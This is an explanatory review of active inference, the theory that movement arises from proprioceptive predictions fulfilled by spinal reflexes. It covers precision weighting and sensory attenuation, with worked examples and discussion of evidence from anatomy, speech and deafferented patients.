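# Active inference: movement as self-fulfilling prediction, and the role of sensory attenuation

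## Perception and action as the reduction of prediction error

Active inference is a theory of how brains perceive and act. It holds that both perception and action reduce prediction error, the difference between the sensations a brain predicts and those it receives. The brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense, and its predictions are never quite right. Perception reduces the error by revising beliefs about the world, and action reduces it by changing what reaches the senses. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues at University College London developed the theory from about 2009. It is part of predictive processing, a wider family of theories that describe the brain as a predictor that learns from its errors.

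In active inference, the brain moves the body by predicting the sensations a movement would produce. It does not work out which muscles must contract and send them commands, as it does on the conventional account. *Active inference and speech motor control* (Bradshaw, Press and Davis, 2026) gives the example of reaching for a cup. The brain predicts the touch, the sight and the bodily feelings that would arise if the hand were grasping the cup. Because the hand is not grasping it, the predictions are wrong, and the resulting errors make the muscles contract until the predictions are right. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) makes the same claim in anatomical terms. The signals that run down from the motor cortex describe the consequences of a movement, and circuits in the spinal cord turn that description into muscle contractions.

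The proponents of active inference came to it from perception, where the idea of a predicting brain is older and easier to accept than it is for movement.

### Models, errors and precision

A small object close by and a large object far away can cast the same image on the retina. To tell them apart, the brain has to combine the image with its own assumptions, such as that objects keep their size as they move. Together, such assumptions form a generative model, an internal model of how causes in the world and the body produce sensations. The brain can run this model forwards, from cause to sensation, to predict what the senses should pick up, or backwards to infer the most likely cause of what they did pick up.

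The hollow face illusion shows how such assumptions affect perception. *Reflections on agranular architecture* (Shipp, Adams and Friston, 2013) includes a picture of a face-shaped hollow that most viewers see as a face bulging outwards, because every face they have met was convex. Without the eyes, nose and mouth, the same cavity looks hollow. This is good evidence that prior knowledge shapes what people see, but much weaker evidence for any particular account of how the brain applies that knowledge, including the fairly specific one that predictive processing proposes.

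The proposal is based on prediction error, the difference between a predicted signal and the signal received. Bradshaw and colleagues imagine someone in a park who takes an approaching shape for a dog. The visual details do not fit a dog, and the resulting error revises the belief until the person sees a fox. Other predictions change too, such as what the animal will sound like, since foxes scream as well as bark. In most versions of the theory, this happens at many levels at once. When someone reads, the meaning of a phrase predicts words, the words predict letters, and the letters predict lines and edges on the page. Predictions pass down this hierarchy and errors pass up it, repeatedly, until little error is left. In this literature, "belief" means a probability distribution that neural activity encodes, and the person need not be aware of it.

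Some prediction errors deserve more weight than others. A shape glimpsed in fog should not overturn a well-founded belief, though the same shape in daylight perhaps should. In the theory, this weight is set by precision, the brain's estimate of how reliable a signal is. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a signal that scatters less around the true value has higher precision. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, compare precision to a volume control on the error signal, and suggest that the brain adjusts the volume by changing how strongly certain cortical neurons respond to their input. The brain's estimate can be wrong. It can also change from one moment to the next while the signal itself stays the same, and the theory's account of movement depends heavily on this.

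The last of the basic terms is proprioception, the sense of the position and movement of one's own body, which receptors in the muscles and joints supply. People rarely notice it until it fails. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), reprints a physician's report on a boy who had lost almost all feeling in his body. With his eyes shut the boy could raise an arm when asked, but after a minute or two it began to sink, and he went on insisting that he was holding it up. When someone held his fingers still, he believed he was opening and closing his hand. (That he could raise the arm at all looks awkward for a theory in which movement starts from proprioceptive errors. But a patient can lose the conscious feeling of a limb while the spinal cord still receives signals from it, so the case does not settle much.)

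### Averaging a belief with a signal

A small calculation shows how precision works. Suppose someone sits at a table in the dark with one hand resting on it. The person's brain starts with the belief that the hand is 10 cm from the table's edge, and the variance of that belief is 4 square centimetres, so its precision is 1/4, or 0.25. A proprioceptive signal then arrives that puts the hand at 16 cm. Its variance is 1, so its precision is also 1. If both distributions have the usual bell shape (Gaussian, in the jargon) and their errors are independent, the best estimate is an average in which each value counts in proportion to its precision:

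$$\text{new belief} = \frac{(0.25 \times 10) + (1 \times 16)}{0.25 + 1} = 14.8 \text{ cm}$$

The signal was four times as precise as the belief, so the estimate ends up four fifths of the way towards it. Writing $b$ for the old belief, $s$ for the signal and $\pi_b$ and $\pi_s$ for their precisions, the same sum becomes a rule for correcting errors:

$$\text{new belief} = b + \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b + \pi_s}\,(s - b)$$

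The bracket on the right is the prediction error, here 6 cm, and the fraction in front of it is the error's weight, here 0.8. Engineers who track aircraft or steer rockets use the same kind of weight and call it the Kalman gain. Friston and Parr treat predictive coding, the error-passing scheme described above, as related to the engineers' method.

If the hand is numb with cold, the variance of the signal rises to 16 and its precision drops to 0.0625. The belief and the signal still disagree by 6 cm, but the lower precision reduces the weight to 0.2, so the belief moves only to 11.2 cm, a quarter as far as before.

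Something similar happens when two senses disagree. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible fake hand at the same time, and the person comes to feel that their hidden hand is closer to the fake one than it really is. *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (2022) attributes this shift to vision locating a hand more precisely than proprioception does.

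### Two ways to remove an error

In the calculation, only the belief changed. Sliding the hand 6 cm towards the edge of the table would also close the 6 cm gap between where the hand should be and where it seems to be. The belief would then stay at 10 cm, and the signal would change to match it.

In speech, the same prediction error can be reduced by revising the prediction or by changing the sound. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a listener who expects the word "head" and hears something closer to "had". The listener can only revise the prediction, and might conclude that the word was "had" or that this speaker has unusual vowels. A speaker who expects to hear themselves say "head" but produces "had" has the same prediction and the same error, but can change the sound by moving the tongue and jaw until the right vowel comes out.

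Revising the belief is called perceptual inference. The meaning of "active inference" is less settled. Bradshaw and colleagues use it only for removing errors by acting, whereas Adams and colleagues use it for perception and action together. The theory takes its name from this broader sense.

The theory treats proprioception as a special case. Adams and colleagues argue that the motor system should fulfil its proprioceptive predictions rather than correct them, and that it does so through reflex arcs, the short nerve circuits behind the knee jerk. Such a prediction isn't based on evidence that the arm is about to move, so it works more like an intention than a forecast, and Shipp and colleagues call it one. One of the main disputes about the theory is whether a single quantity can represent both what a person believes and what a person intends.

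### Where the ideas came from

The account of perception goes back to the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. A blow to the eyeball makes a person see light, though no light has entered the eye. In his lecture *The Facts of Perception* (1878), Helmholtz concluded from facts like this that sensations are "signs, not images" of their causes, and that the perceiver has to work out the causes from the signs. He had earlier called this process unconscious inference, but had dropped the phrase by 1878 for fear that readers would confuse it with an idea of Schopenhauer's. In the same lecture, he described each movement that changes how things look as an experiment that tests whether the observer has understood how those things lie in space.

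The idea about action goes back to William James. He argued that a voluntary movement must be preceded by an anticipation of its "sensible effects", meaning how it will feel, look or sound, and that in simple cases this anticipation is enough to produce the movement. For example, a person in conversation notices dust on their sleeve and brushes it away without deciding to. James called this ideo-motor action, a term he borrowed from the physiologist William Carpenter. Carpenter had seen it as a curiosity, but James considered it the normal form of voluntary movement. His evidence was mostly introspection and clinical anecdote.

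A century later, Rao and Ballard (1999) built a working model of a predicting brain in *Predictive coding in the visual cortex*. In their layered network, connections from higher to lower visual areas carried predictions, and connections in the other direction carried only the residual errors. After exposure to photographs of natural scenes, the artificial neurons responded much like certain real neurons in the visual cortex. Some of the error-carrying neurons also reproduced a known property of real cells, responding less to a line once it extended beyond a certain length. The network could perceive but not act, and Friston extended the idea by letting errors drive movement as well as belief. He did so within the broader and more contested free energy principle, which holds that any system that keeps itself in existence can be described as minimising a quantity closely related to prediction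 error. The philosopher Andy Clark popularised the name "predictive processing" in 2013. According to Friston and Parr, Clark wanted a term that included action without committing to the whole of that principle.

### Two problems

If the brain moves the body by predicting sensations, accurate perception can stop a movement before it starts. Suppose a person is sitting still, with a hand 30 cm from a cup. To start the reach, the brain must predict the sensations of a moving arm. For simplicity, suppose it predicts that the hand is already at the cup. Every signal from the muscles and joints indicates that the hand has not moved. If the prediction and the signals have the same precisions as in the dark-table example, the averaging rule moves the belief four fifths of the way back, to a point 24 cm short of the cup. Perceptual inference has worked correctly, since the hand is at rest, but it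 has removed most of the error that was supposed to cause the movement before any muscle has contracted. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, describe this as a conflict between action and perception, because a person can move only if predictions override accurate evidence that they are not moving.

James noticed something close to this and suggested a way to feel it. A person holds a finger straight while trying to feel as if it were bending. The finger soon tingles with the imagined change of position, but it doesn't move, because the person also has in mind that it is not moving. James wrote that once the person stops attending to that knowledge, the finger bends with no effort. Proponents of active inference give a comparable explanation in terms of precision. They propose that the brain briefly reduces the weight it gives to evidence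 that the body is still, which they call sensory attenuation.

Other people's movements raise a different problem. The theory uses one generative model both for making a movement and for recognising it in someone else. A person watching a friend reach for a cup understands the sight using the same model that would produce the reach, and that model predicts how a reach feels as well as how it looks. The model therefore predicts that the watcher's arm is moving when it is still. In the friend, the same mismatch produces the reach. Shipp and colleagues ask why people do not automatically mimic whatever they see, noting that young infants sometimes do.

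Adults do this to some extent too. James quotes the philosopher Hermann Lotze on spectators at billiards or a fencing match, whose arms make slight movements along with the player's, more so the more absorbed they are. Still, the spectators do not play the shot. In active inference, the explanation again involves precision, but it has to solve both problems. Simply giving bodily predictions more weight would move the sitter's arm towards the cup, but it would also move the spectator's arm.

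## How a predicted sensation becomes a movement

The examples of the sitter and the spectator raise the question of when a prediction should move the body. Proponents of active inference start with the knee-jerk reflex to explain how a prediction can move the body at all.

When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches slightly. Muscle spindles, receptors inside the muscle that respond to its length and how fast that length is changing, send signals along fast nerve fibres to the spinal cord. There the signals excite alpha motor neurons, the cells that make muscles contract. The thigh muscle shortens, the leg kicks and the spindles fire less. Adams and colleagues interpret this as the removal of a prediction error. The tap made the muscle longer than signals from the brain implied it should be, and the contraction restored the match. On their account, voluntary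 movement works the same way, except that the error arises from a change in the brain's prediction rather than a stretch of the muscle.

### From an intention to a contraction

A reach for a cup starts high in the hierarchy, with an expectation about the hand and the cup that contains no detail about muscles. The generative model turns this expectation into predictions for each sense. Visual predictions, about how the hand will look as it crosses the table, go to visual areas of the brain. Proprioceptive predictions are about how the arm will feel, meaning the length of each muscle and the angle of each joint from moment to moment, and they run from the motor cortex down the spinal cord.

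There they meet the signals from the spindles. In *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, Parr, Ramstead and Friston describe the comparison as a subtraction at the cell membrane. One input excites the cell and the other inhibits it, so the cell's voltage does not change when the two match. If the reach requires the elbow to straighten, the triceps must shorten. The prediction is for a short triceps, but the spindles signal a long one, as if someone had tapped its tendon. The alpha motor neurons fire, the triceps shortens, and the error disappears. By then the prediction has moved to the next point along the path, so the arm keeps following the prediction until the reach is complete.

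Gamma motor neurons, a second set of cells, tighten small fibres inside the spindles, which changes the spindles' sensitivity. In the theory, alpha motor neurons carry the prediction error and gamma motor neurons help to set its precision. In the spinal cord, precision amounts to reflex gain, or how strongly reflex arcs contract muscles to remove a mismatch.

Adams and colleagues sketch three spinal circuits that could carry out the subtraction, but they don't choose between them. The circuits differ in the cells they use and in which input is inhibitory, and all three are consistent with known anatomy. The comparison at the motor neuron, which the rest of the account depends on, is therefore still a hypothesis about wiring.

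Errors in the other senses reach the muscles indirectly. If the hand looks as though it will miss the cup, the visual error changes the brain's beliefs about the movement, and those beliefs change the proprioceptive predictions. Bradshaw and colleagues describe the same indirect route in speech, where an error in the sound of a vowel can move the tongue only by changing the prediction of how the tongue should feel.

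### The two equations

Perrinet, Adams and Friston (2014), in *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays*, express perception and action as two equations that operate together:

$$\dot{\tilde{\mu}} = D\tilde{\mu} - \partial_{\tilde{\mu}} F(\tilde{s}, \tilde{\mu})$$

$$\dot{a} = -\partial_a F(\tilde{s}, \tilde{\mu})$$

The first equation describes how beliefs change and the second how action changes. The symbols mean the following:

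- $\mu$ is the brain's current estimate of things it cannot sense directly, such as where the hand is.
- $s$ is the sensory input, and $a$ is the action.
- A dot over a symbol means its rate of change.
- A tilde means that the symbol stands for a whole list: a value, its velocity, its acceleration and so on.
- $D$ reads the expected motion off that list. A belief about a moving ball should itself move, even when there is no error to correct.
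- $F$ is free energy. It is an upper limit on surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the generative model gives to the sensory input. Under simplifying assumptions, $F$ comes down to the squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision.
- $\partial_{\tilde{\mu}} F$ is the gradient of free energy with respect to beliefs, or how steeply $F$ rises as the beliefs change. $\partial_a F$ is the same for action.

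The minus signs mean that beliefs and actions both change in the direction that lowers free energy. The equations are coupled because action changes the sensory input, which changes the beliefs, which determine the next action.

Action cannot change a belief directly. It can lower free energy only by changing what the senses pick up, so for a single signal the second equation reduces to

$$\dot{a} = -\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}\,\pi_s\,(s - g(\mu))$$

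Here $g(\mu)$ is the predicted signal, $\pi_s$ is the precision of the error, and $\partial s/\partial a$ is how much the signal changes with the action. Brown and colleagues conclude from an equation of this form that action is only a reflex, so all the intelligence of a movement has to come from the predictions.

The cup from the previous section shows the equations at work. The hand starts at 0 cm, the brain's prior belief $b$ puts it at the cup, 30 cm away, and the precisions are again 0.25 for the belief and 1 for the signal. Free energy, leaving out constants, is then

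$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_s (s-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_b(\mu - b)^2$$

If one unit of action moves the hand one centimetre, the two equations become

$$\dot{\mu} = \pi_s(s-\mu) - \pi_b(\mu - b), \qquad \dot{a} = \pi_s(\mu - s)$$

Suppose that beliefs settle much faster than the arm moves. The estimate drops at once to 6 cm, as the averaging rule requires, so the reflex has an error of 6 cm to correct instead of 30 cm. The estimate then rises as the hand moves. When the hand is at 15 cm, the estimate is 18 cm, and when the hand is at 25 cm, the estimate is 26 cm. Both reach 30 cm together, which reduces the error to zero.

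In this simplest version, the hand reaches its target only because nothing revises the prior belief. Throughout the movement, the reflex responds to a fifth of the remaining distance. A real arm has weight and friction, and higher levels of the brain might drop the intention, so the theory also needs sensory attenuation.

The same precision, $\pi_s$, appears in both equations, so lowering it to protect the intention would weaken the reflex by the same amount. Adams and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing that the error is computed twice, once in the spinal cord to drive the muscles and once on the way to the sensory cortex to inform perception. Each copy has its own gain, so the brain could in principle reduce ascending precision (the weight given to bodily errors as they travel up to revise beliefs) while keeping reflex gain high. The equations don't require two copies, so the case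 for them has to come from anatomy.

### What the theory removes, and where the work goes

In standard motor control theory, the brain reaches for the cup by using an inverse model to turn a desired hand position into commands for dozens of muscles. This is difficult because many combinations of joint angles and muscle forces put the hand in the same place, and because swinging the forearm also twists the shoulder. The brain also sends a copy of the commands, called an efference copy, to a forward model that predicts the resulting sensations. It can then estimate where the arm is before slow feedback arrives. In optimal control, the leading version of this theory, the brain chooses the commands that minimise a quantity such as error or effort. Todorov and Jordan used optimal control in the early 2000s to explain why people correct the errors that interfere with a task and leave the others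 uncorrected.

| Component | Its job in optimal control | What does that job in active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Motor command | Drives the muscles | A proprioceptive prediction, which reflex arcs turn into contraction |
| Inverse model | Turns a desired movement into commands | The generative model, which supplies the felt positions, and the reflex arcs, which supply the contractions |
| Efference copy | Gives the forward model the command | Nothing, because the descending signal is already a sensory prediction |
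| Forward model | Predicts sensations from commands | The generative model, which predicts them from the intended movement |
| Cost function | Ranks possible movements | Prior beliefs about how the movement will go |

Adams and colleagues claim that this makes the inverse problem almost trivial. To make a particular stretch receptor signal as predicted, the spinal cord only has to contract or relax the muscle that contains it. That is plausible for the last step, from felt position to contraction, but the generative model still has to perform the earlier step, from a place in the room to a set of felt positions. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker who knows how a vowel should sound must similarly infer how the tongue and jaw should feel, and they call learning that mapping an important challenge for the theory.

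The twisting forces between joints are also a problem for a simple reflex, because they depend on several muscles at once. Some neurons in the motor cortex combine information about forces at several joints, which suggests an inverse model. Adams and colleagues reply that a generative model would need the same information. They may be right, but then such recordings can't support their side either. Replacing the cost function with prior beliefs also raises the question of where those beliefs come from. They suggest that some are innate and that people learn most of them during development, but leave the details for elsewhere.

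### Feldman's alternative

The idea that the brain leaves the details of contraction to reflexes is older than active inference. In 1953 the physiologist P. A. Merton proposed that descending signals go to the gamma motor neurons and set a desired muscle length, which the stretch reflex then achieves. Researchers rejected this servo hypothesis after finding that alpha and gamma motor neurons fire together rather than one after the other, and that the stretch reflex is too weak to move the muscle to the desired length by itself.

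Its successor is Anatol Feldman's equilibrium-point hypothesis, now often called threshold control theory. On this view, the brain sets the threshold of the stretch reflex, the length beyond which a muscle starts to resist being stretched. The limb then comes to rest at the equilibrium point, where the muscle's force balances the load. If the load increases, the limb settles somewhere else, even though the signal from the brain has not changed.

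Feldman's theory also doesn't need an inverse model to compute muscle commands, and Adams and colleagues present it as a close relative of active inference. They list two essential differences. A threshold isn't a prediction, so a departure from it isn't a prediction error. And Feldman's descending signals lead to a resting point, whereas those in active inference specify the whole course of a movement, including its speed and acceleration. Parr and colleagues, however, treat equilibrium points as proprioceptive predictions and consider the two theories largely compatible, though expressed in different vocabularies. Their reading makes active inference easier to accept for anyone who already accepts Feldman's theory, but it also makes it harder to say what the word "prediction" adds.

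The two camps disagree about why people often have exaggerated reflexes after a stroke damages the pathway from the motor cortex to the spinal cord. Parr and colleagues infer that the pathway normally holds reflex gain down. As further evidence, they cite stiff person syndrome, in which the immune system attacks an enzyme that spinal cells need to make an inhibitory transmitter, and reflexes again become exaggerated. Feldman's followers think a stroke lowers the reflex threshold, so that muscles begin to resist stretch at shorter lengths than they should.

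The weakness of the stretch reflex, which undermined the servo hypothesis, is also a problem for active inference, which relies on the reflex even more. Adams and colleagues answer that the brain also strengthens the reflex. They note that certain cells in the motor cortex connect directly to spinal motor neurons, most strongly to those for the small muscles of the hand, where the stretch reflex is weakest. They propose that most of these cells carry predictions of precision. Someone who thinks the brain sends motor commands would say that these cells carry commands to the muscles that need the finest control.

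### The anatomical argument

If the signals from the motor cortex are predictions, they should travel along the same kind of pathway as predictions elsewhere in the brain. Adams and colleagues used the visual system as their standard, where ascending connections are mostly "driving", meaning they can make the receiving cell fire, and descending connections are mostly "modulatory", meaning they change how the cell responds to its other inputs. Descending fibres also branch more widely, tend to outnumber the ascending ones, and rely more on NMDA receptors, which pass current only when the cell is already partly active. Adams and colleagues argue that a motor command should be driving, because it has to make a muscle contract, whereas a prediction should be modulatory, because how a movement will feel depends on the limb's current position.

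Most of the evidence they collected, largely from monkeys, fits the second description:

- A single fibre from the motor cortex can branch to motor neurons for several different muscle groups. The sensory signals coming in are much more specific. Of 152 motor cortex neurons that responded when an experimenter moved a monkey's forelimb, 110 responded to one joint only.
- Ghosh and Porter (1988) stimulated two areas that send fibres to the motor cortex. Stimulating a sensory area produced responses in 90% of the motor cortex neurons they recorded, and stimulating the premotor area, which lies higher in the hierarchy, produced responses in 30%. Yet the premotor area sends more fibres.
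- Shima and Tanji (1998) blocked NMDA receptors in the motor cortex. This affected 10% of the neurons that responded to input from the sensory cortex, but about 55% of those that responded to input from a higher motor area.
- One fibre from the motor cortex changes the voltage of a spinal motor neuron by 25 to 120 microvolts. Connections within the cortex often produce more than 1,000.

Electrical stimulation of the motor cortex also supports this account. Michael Graziano found that stimulating one spot activated a monkey's biceps or its triceps depending on how far the arm was bent. Half a second of stimulation brought the arm to the same place wherever it had started. A prediction of the final position could produce this result, but a fixed command to the muscles could not. The finding is controversial because stimulation this long is unnatural and may override the cortex's normal output.

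One test went against the theory. Ascending and descending fibres start in different layers of the cortex in sensory areas, but mainly in the same layers in motor areas. Adams and colleagues then compared the proportions of cells in each layer and found that descending fibres start somewhat deeper on average. Relaxing a criterion after seeing the data weakens a test, even if the new criterion is reasonable. They also admit that their conclusions about where fibres end rest on an "uncomfortably small number" of reports.

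A more basic doubt is whether a command must be driving and independent of context, as the argument assumes. A proponent of commands could hold that the spinal cord adjusts them to the position of the limb. Modulatory connections would then fit both theories.

In sensory areas, the fourth of the cortex's six layers is a dense band of small cells that receives ascending signals. In the motor cortex, this layer is so thin that anatomists long described it as missing. Shipp and colleagues note that no one had proposed a function for this feature, although it has been famous for a century. They argue that errors in sensory areas have to travel upwards to correct beliefs, whereas reflexes remove motor errors in the spinal cord. The motor cortex therefore has few errors to receive and little use for layer 4.

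Shipp and colleagues support this explanation of the thin layer 4 with evidence from development. The layer is visible in the motor cortex of a human foetus at eight months and recedes later, as the child, on their account, learns to move and the reflexes deal with more of the errors. In infants with cerebral palsy, researchers have linked an abnormally persistent layer 4 to severe motor impairment. Shipp and colleagues would expect this link, but early brain damage could cause both. As Adams and colleagues accept, the motor cortex also receives signals from the limbs, and some rapid corrections pass through it. They also mention the possibility that the motor cortex works largely in loops with the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, which may not need a detailed input layer. The thin layer fits the theory well, but it does little to rule out the alternatives.

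### Speech and slow feedback

A controller that relies on feedback has trouble with fast movements, because the body has already moved further by the time the feedback arrives. Speech is a good test case, and Bradshaw and colleagues compare active inference with the two most influential models of speech control.

In the DIVA model of speech production, a speaker has stored instructions for each sound and runs them without waiting for feedback. A separate system compares the sound of the voice with a target and corrects errors. Over time it also improves the stored instructions, so adults hardly need it. Another model, state feedback control, has no stored instructions. It compares the desired position of the tongue, lips and jaw with an estimate of their present position, and uses an efference copy to keep the estimate up to date. Like state feedback control, active inference uses feedback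 control throughout, but it has no efference copy and takes its information directly from proprioception.

Reflexes can correct speech as it happens only if proprioception is fast, and in the mouth it seems to be. When experimenters push a speaker's jaw off course, the muscles respond within about 20 milliseconds. When they alter the sound of the speaker's voice, the response takes about 100 to 150 milliseconds. A reflex arc that uses the jaw's felt position could therefore correct a syllable when a correction based on hearing would come too late.

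It is harder to establish whether speech needs proprioception, as the theory claims. Researchers have anaesthetised speakers' mouths and found effects that range from negligible to significant. But the anaesthetic probably blocked touch and left proprioception largely intact, and one common nerve block may fail in a fifth to a quarter of cases. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that this claim is currently difficult to evaluate.

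Vision has no such fast route. According to Perrinet and colleagues, an image takes about 50 milliseconds to get from the eye to the brain areas that process motion, and a signal takes another 40 to reach the eye muscles. A tennis ball travelling at 20 metres per second moves a metre during the first delay and 80 centimetres during the second. Their solution uses the lists of values, velocities and accelerations that the tildes stand for. If the brain represents a position $x$ together with its velocity $x'$ and acceleration $x''$, it can project the position forward by a delay $\tau$:

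$$x(t+\tau) = x + \tau x' + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2 x'' + \dots$$

For the ball, adding 0.05 seconds of travel at 20 metres per second restores the missing metre. Perrinet and colleagues built this correction into a simulated eye that follows a moving dot, and it removed the difficulties that the delays caused. People do something similar. Their eyes follow a regularly swinging target with almost no lag after a cycle or two, but lag by at least about 100 milliseconds when the motion is unpredictable.

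Parr and colleagues still give this as their main reply to the problem of delays. It lets the theory handle delays in principle, but the brain has to know how long each delay is, and projecting a smooth path forward does not help with an unexpected knock. The projection also does much the same job as the forward model in standard theory, since it estimates the present from past information. Active inference therefore removes the efference copy but still needs the prediction that the copy supported.

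Adams and colleagues use the delays to make a testable claim that the cells sending predictions to the spinal cord should send no branches to the sensory cortex. Predictions sent to the spinal cord have to represent the near future because they take time to arrive, while those sent to the sensory cortex have to represent the recent past because the sensations they are meant to match are already old. They found no evidence against this claim, though they do not report that anyone had looked for any.

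### Spindles as adjustable sensors

The gamma motor neurons can change how sensitive the spindles are, so the spindles' signals don't depend on muscle length alone. The brain could use this to prepare a movement. Before a reach that will stretch a certain muscle, for instance, it might make that muscle's spindles less sensitive, which would weaken the muscle's stretch reflex.

This would make sense, since a muscle that resists stretching hinders the reach. It would also fit a theory in which gamma motor neurons help to set precision. But it would complicate the comparison in the spinal cord. If the brain alters the sensor as well as the prediction, a fall in the spindle's signal could mean that the muscle is shorter or only that the spindle is less sensitive, so the prediction has to account for the change in sensitivity. Standard theory could explain this retuning just as easily, as a separate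 command that prepares the muscles.

### Moving without feedback

Umeda, Yokoyama and colleagues (2024), in *Future spinal reflex is embedded in primary motor cortex output*, measured how much movement depends on reflexes in two monkeys that reached for and grasped an object. They recorded simultaneously from the motor cortex, the nerve fibres that carry sensation from the arm, and the arm muscles. Activity in the motor cortex matched the sensory signals that arrived about 75 milliseconds later. It also matched muscle activity at two delays. The first, of 5 to 40 milliseconds, reflects the direct route down the spinal cord. The second, of 80 to 115 milliseconds, reflects a longer route in which the arm moves, its receptors respond and the reflex acts on the muscles. When the researchers disrupted the sensory fibres, only the match at the longer delay shrank.

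The motor cortex, then, anticipates what the arm will feel and uses the reflex that follows, much as active inference requires. But some of the muscle activity remains when sensation is lost. Umeda and colleagues themselves conclude that the motor cortex has a forward model of the reflexes and adjusts its output accordingly, which is closer to standard theory than to active inference.

A disease of the large sensory nerve fibres can abolish all feedback from the muscle spindles while leaving the motor nerves intact. In 1982 John Rothwell and colleagues described one such man, G.O., who was severely disabled but could still make many learned hand movements quickly and accurately. He could draw figures of eight in the air but could not grasp a pen. If movement depends on comparing a prediction with feedback, it is not obvious how he could make these movements.

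In a reply quoted by the philosopher Jona Vance in *Action Prevents Error*, Adams and colleagues argue that there is still a prediction error when the sensory signal is missing. With nothing to subtract, the whole prediction becomes the error and drives the muscles, while vision makes up for some of what is lost. They add that patients' difficulties fit this account. In one experiment, two patients mimed slicing bread with their eyes shut, and their shoulders and elbows reversed direction at different times. Adams and colleagues take this to mean that the patients' plans were intact but the spinal step that turns plans into coordinated contractions had failed.

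Parr and colleagues also use the theory to explain why the outstretched arms of patients like these begin to drift and waver when they close their eyes. They suggest that small fluctuations in the brain's predictions, which feedback would normally keep in check, go straight to the muscles. Standard theory has a similar explanation, however, since motor commands would also drift if nothing corrected them.

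Vance accepts that the theory allows these patients to move, but objects that it does not explain how they move accurately. In a healthy person, the error shrinks as the arm approaches its target, and the muscles stop contracting when the error is gone. In a patient, no sensation from the arm is subtracted from the prediction, so the same prediction should produce a very different contraction. Yet Messier and colleagues (2003) found that one patient, with his eyes closed, made fast reaches as accurately as healthy people. His errors were much larger than theirs only when he moved at a slow or natural speed.

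Perhaps the patients' brains have learned to send different predictions, which produce the right contractions without any feedback. Vance thinks this unlikely, because there is no sign that patients go through a period of relearning, and because G.O. could still drive his old car, even at night, but could not learn to drive a new one. If his brain could rewrite its predictions for the old car, it should have been able to do the same for the new one. The driving evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one patient, and keeping an old skill may be easier than learning a new one for many other reasons.

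A better reply to the finding about speed is that a fast reach is nearly over before feedback can affect it, so healthy people must also rely largely on the descending signal for such reaches. Losing feedback would then matter mainly for slow movements, as Messier and colleagues found. But if the descending signal can produce an accurate reach with almost no help from the comparison, it does what a motor command does, and calling it a prediction changes little for fast movements.

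Vance also asks why patients feel nothing in limbs they can move. Many predictive processing theorists think that experience depends on the brain's predictions, and the patients' brains must still be predicting how their limbs will feel. This is a problem only for those who hold that view. A proponent of active inference could say that people also need some input from a limb to feel it.

Vance's proposal keeps predictive processing but restores the motor command. A separate system sends commands to the muscles, and an efference copy lets the brain predict how the movement will feel. The movement then prevents the prediction error that would have arisen if the body had stayed still. This easily explains the patients, who can still make movements but have lost the means of correcting them. But it also brings back the inverse model, and it doesn't specifically explain why layer 4 of the motor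 cortex is so thin.

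## Why the evidence of not moving has to be turned down

In Vance's proposal, a motor command can start a movement regardless of what the brain believes about the body. Active inference has no such command, so a movement has to start from a prediction of how moving will feel, and that prediction is false when the brain makes it. Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, call this prediction counterfactual because it describes signals the body would send only if it were already moving.

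Perception can remove most of the resulting error before the reflexes do, as it did for the person sitting 30 cm from a cup. Perception starts reducing the error sooner because a muscle takes time to build force and an arm takes time to gather speed. Until the arm moves, the receptors in its muscles and joints keep signalling that it is at rest.

*Autism, oxytocin and interoception* (2014) extends the difficulty from limbs to the automatic responses that regulate the inside of the body, which on this theory also work by making predictions come true. For example, a brain that predicted a warm body on a cold day could come to expect a colder one instead, and the blood vessels in the skin would never narrow to keep the heat in.

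The proposed solution is a brief fall in ascending precision, called "sensory attenuation". Psychologists already used the term for the way sensations people cause themselves feel weaker than the same sensations from outside. Brown and colleagues propose that the fall in precision causes this weaker feeling. Standard motor control theory explains the feeling differently, but Limanowski and colleagues note that only active inference makes attenuation a condition of moving at all.

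### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly ascending precision can affect a movement. An arm starts at position 0, and the person intends to move it to position 1. The intention is a prior belief with a precision of 1. The cup example in the previous section left out weight and friction, so here a spring pulls the arm back towards 0, with a force equal to the distance it has moved. The reflexes pull the arm towards the position where the brain believes it to be. Their force is 9 times the gap between the believed position, $\mu$, and the felt position, $s$, so the reflex gain is 9. The arm stops where the two forces balance:

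$$9(\mu - s) = s, \quad \text{so} \quad s = 0.9\mu$$

The belief is a compromise between the intention and the felt position. It settles where the pull of the senses, weighted by the ascending precision $P$, equals the pull of the intention:

$$P(\mu - s) = 1 - \mu$$

Putting $0.9\mu$ in place of $s$ gives

$$\mu = \frac{1}{1 + 0.1P}$$

| Ascending precision $P$ | Belief before the arm moves | Belief once the arm settles | Final position of the arm |
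|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The arm covers about 89% of the intended distance when $P$ is 0.1, 45% when it is 10 and 8% when it is 100. The reflexes are equally strong in all three cases, but the error that drives them is smaller when $P$ is larger. When $P$ is 100, sensory evidence has reduced the belief to a hundredth of the intended distance before the arm moves.

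Bradshaw and colleagues illustrate active inference with a proprioceptive prediction that stays fixed while the body moves to match it. In this example, the belief only comes close to staying fixed, and does so as $P$ approaches zero.

Low ascending precision also has a drawback. If someone holds the arm at 0 while $P$ is 0.1, the belief stays at 0.91, so the brain represents the arm as almost at its target when it hasn't moved. The boy in James's report made the same mistake when someone held his fingers still, although in his case the feeling was missing altogether.

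Limanowski and Friston (2020) reply in *Attenuating oneself* that the attenuation only needs to be brief, for instance at the start of a movement, after which the senses can guide the brain again. They argue that if it never ended, a person's beliefs about their own body would become so unrealistic that the person could no longer act properly and would probably die.

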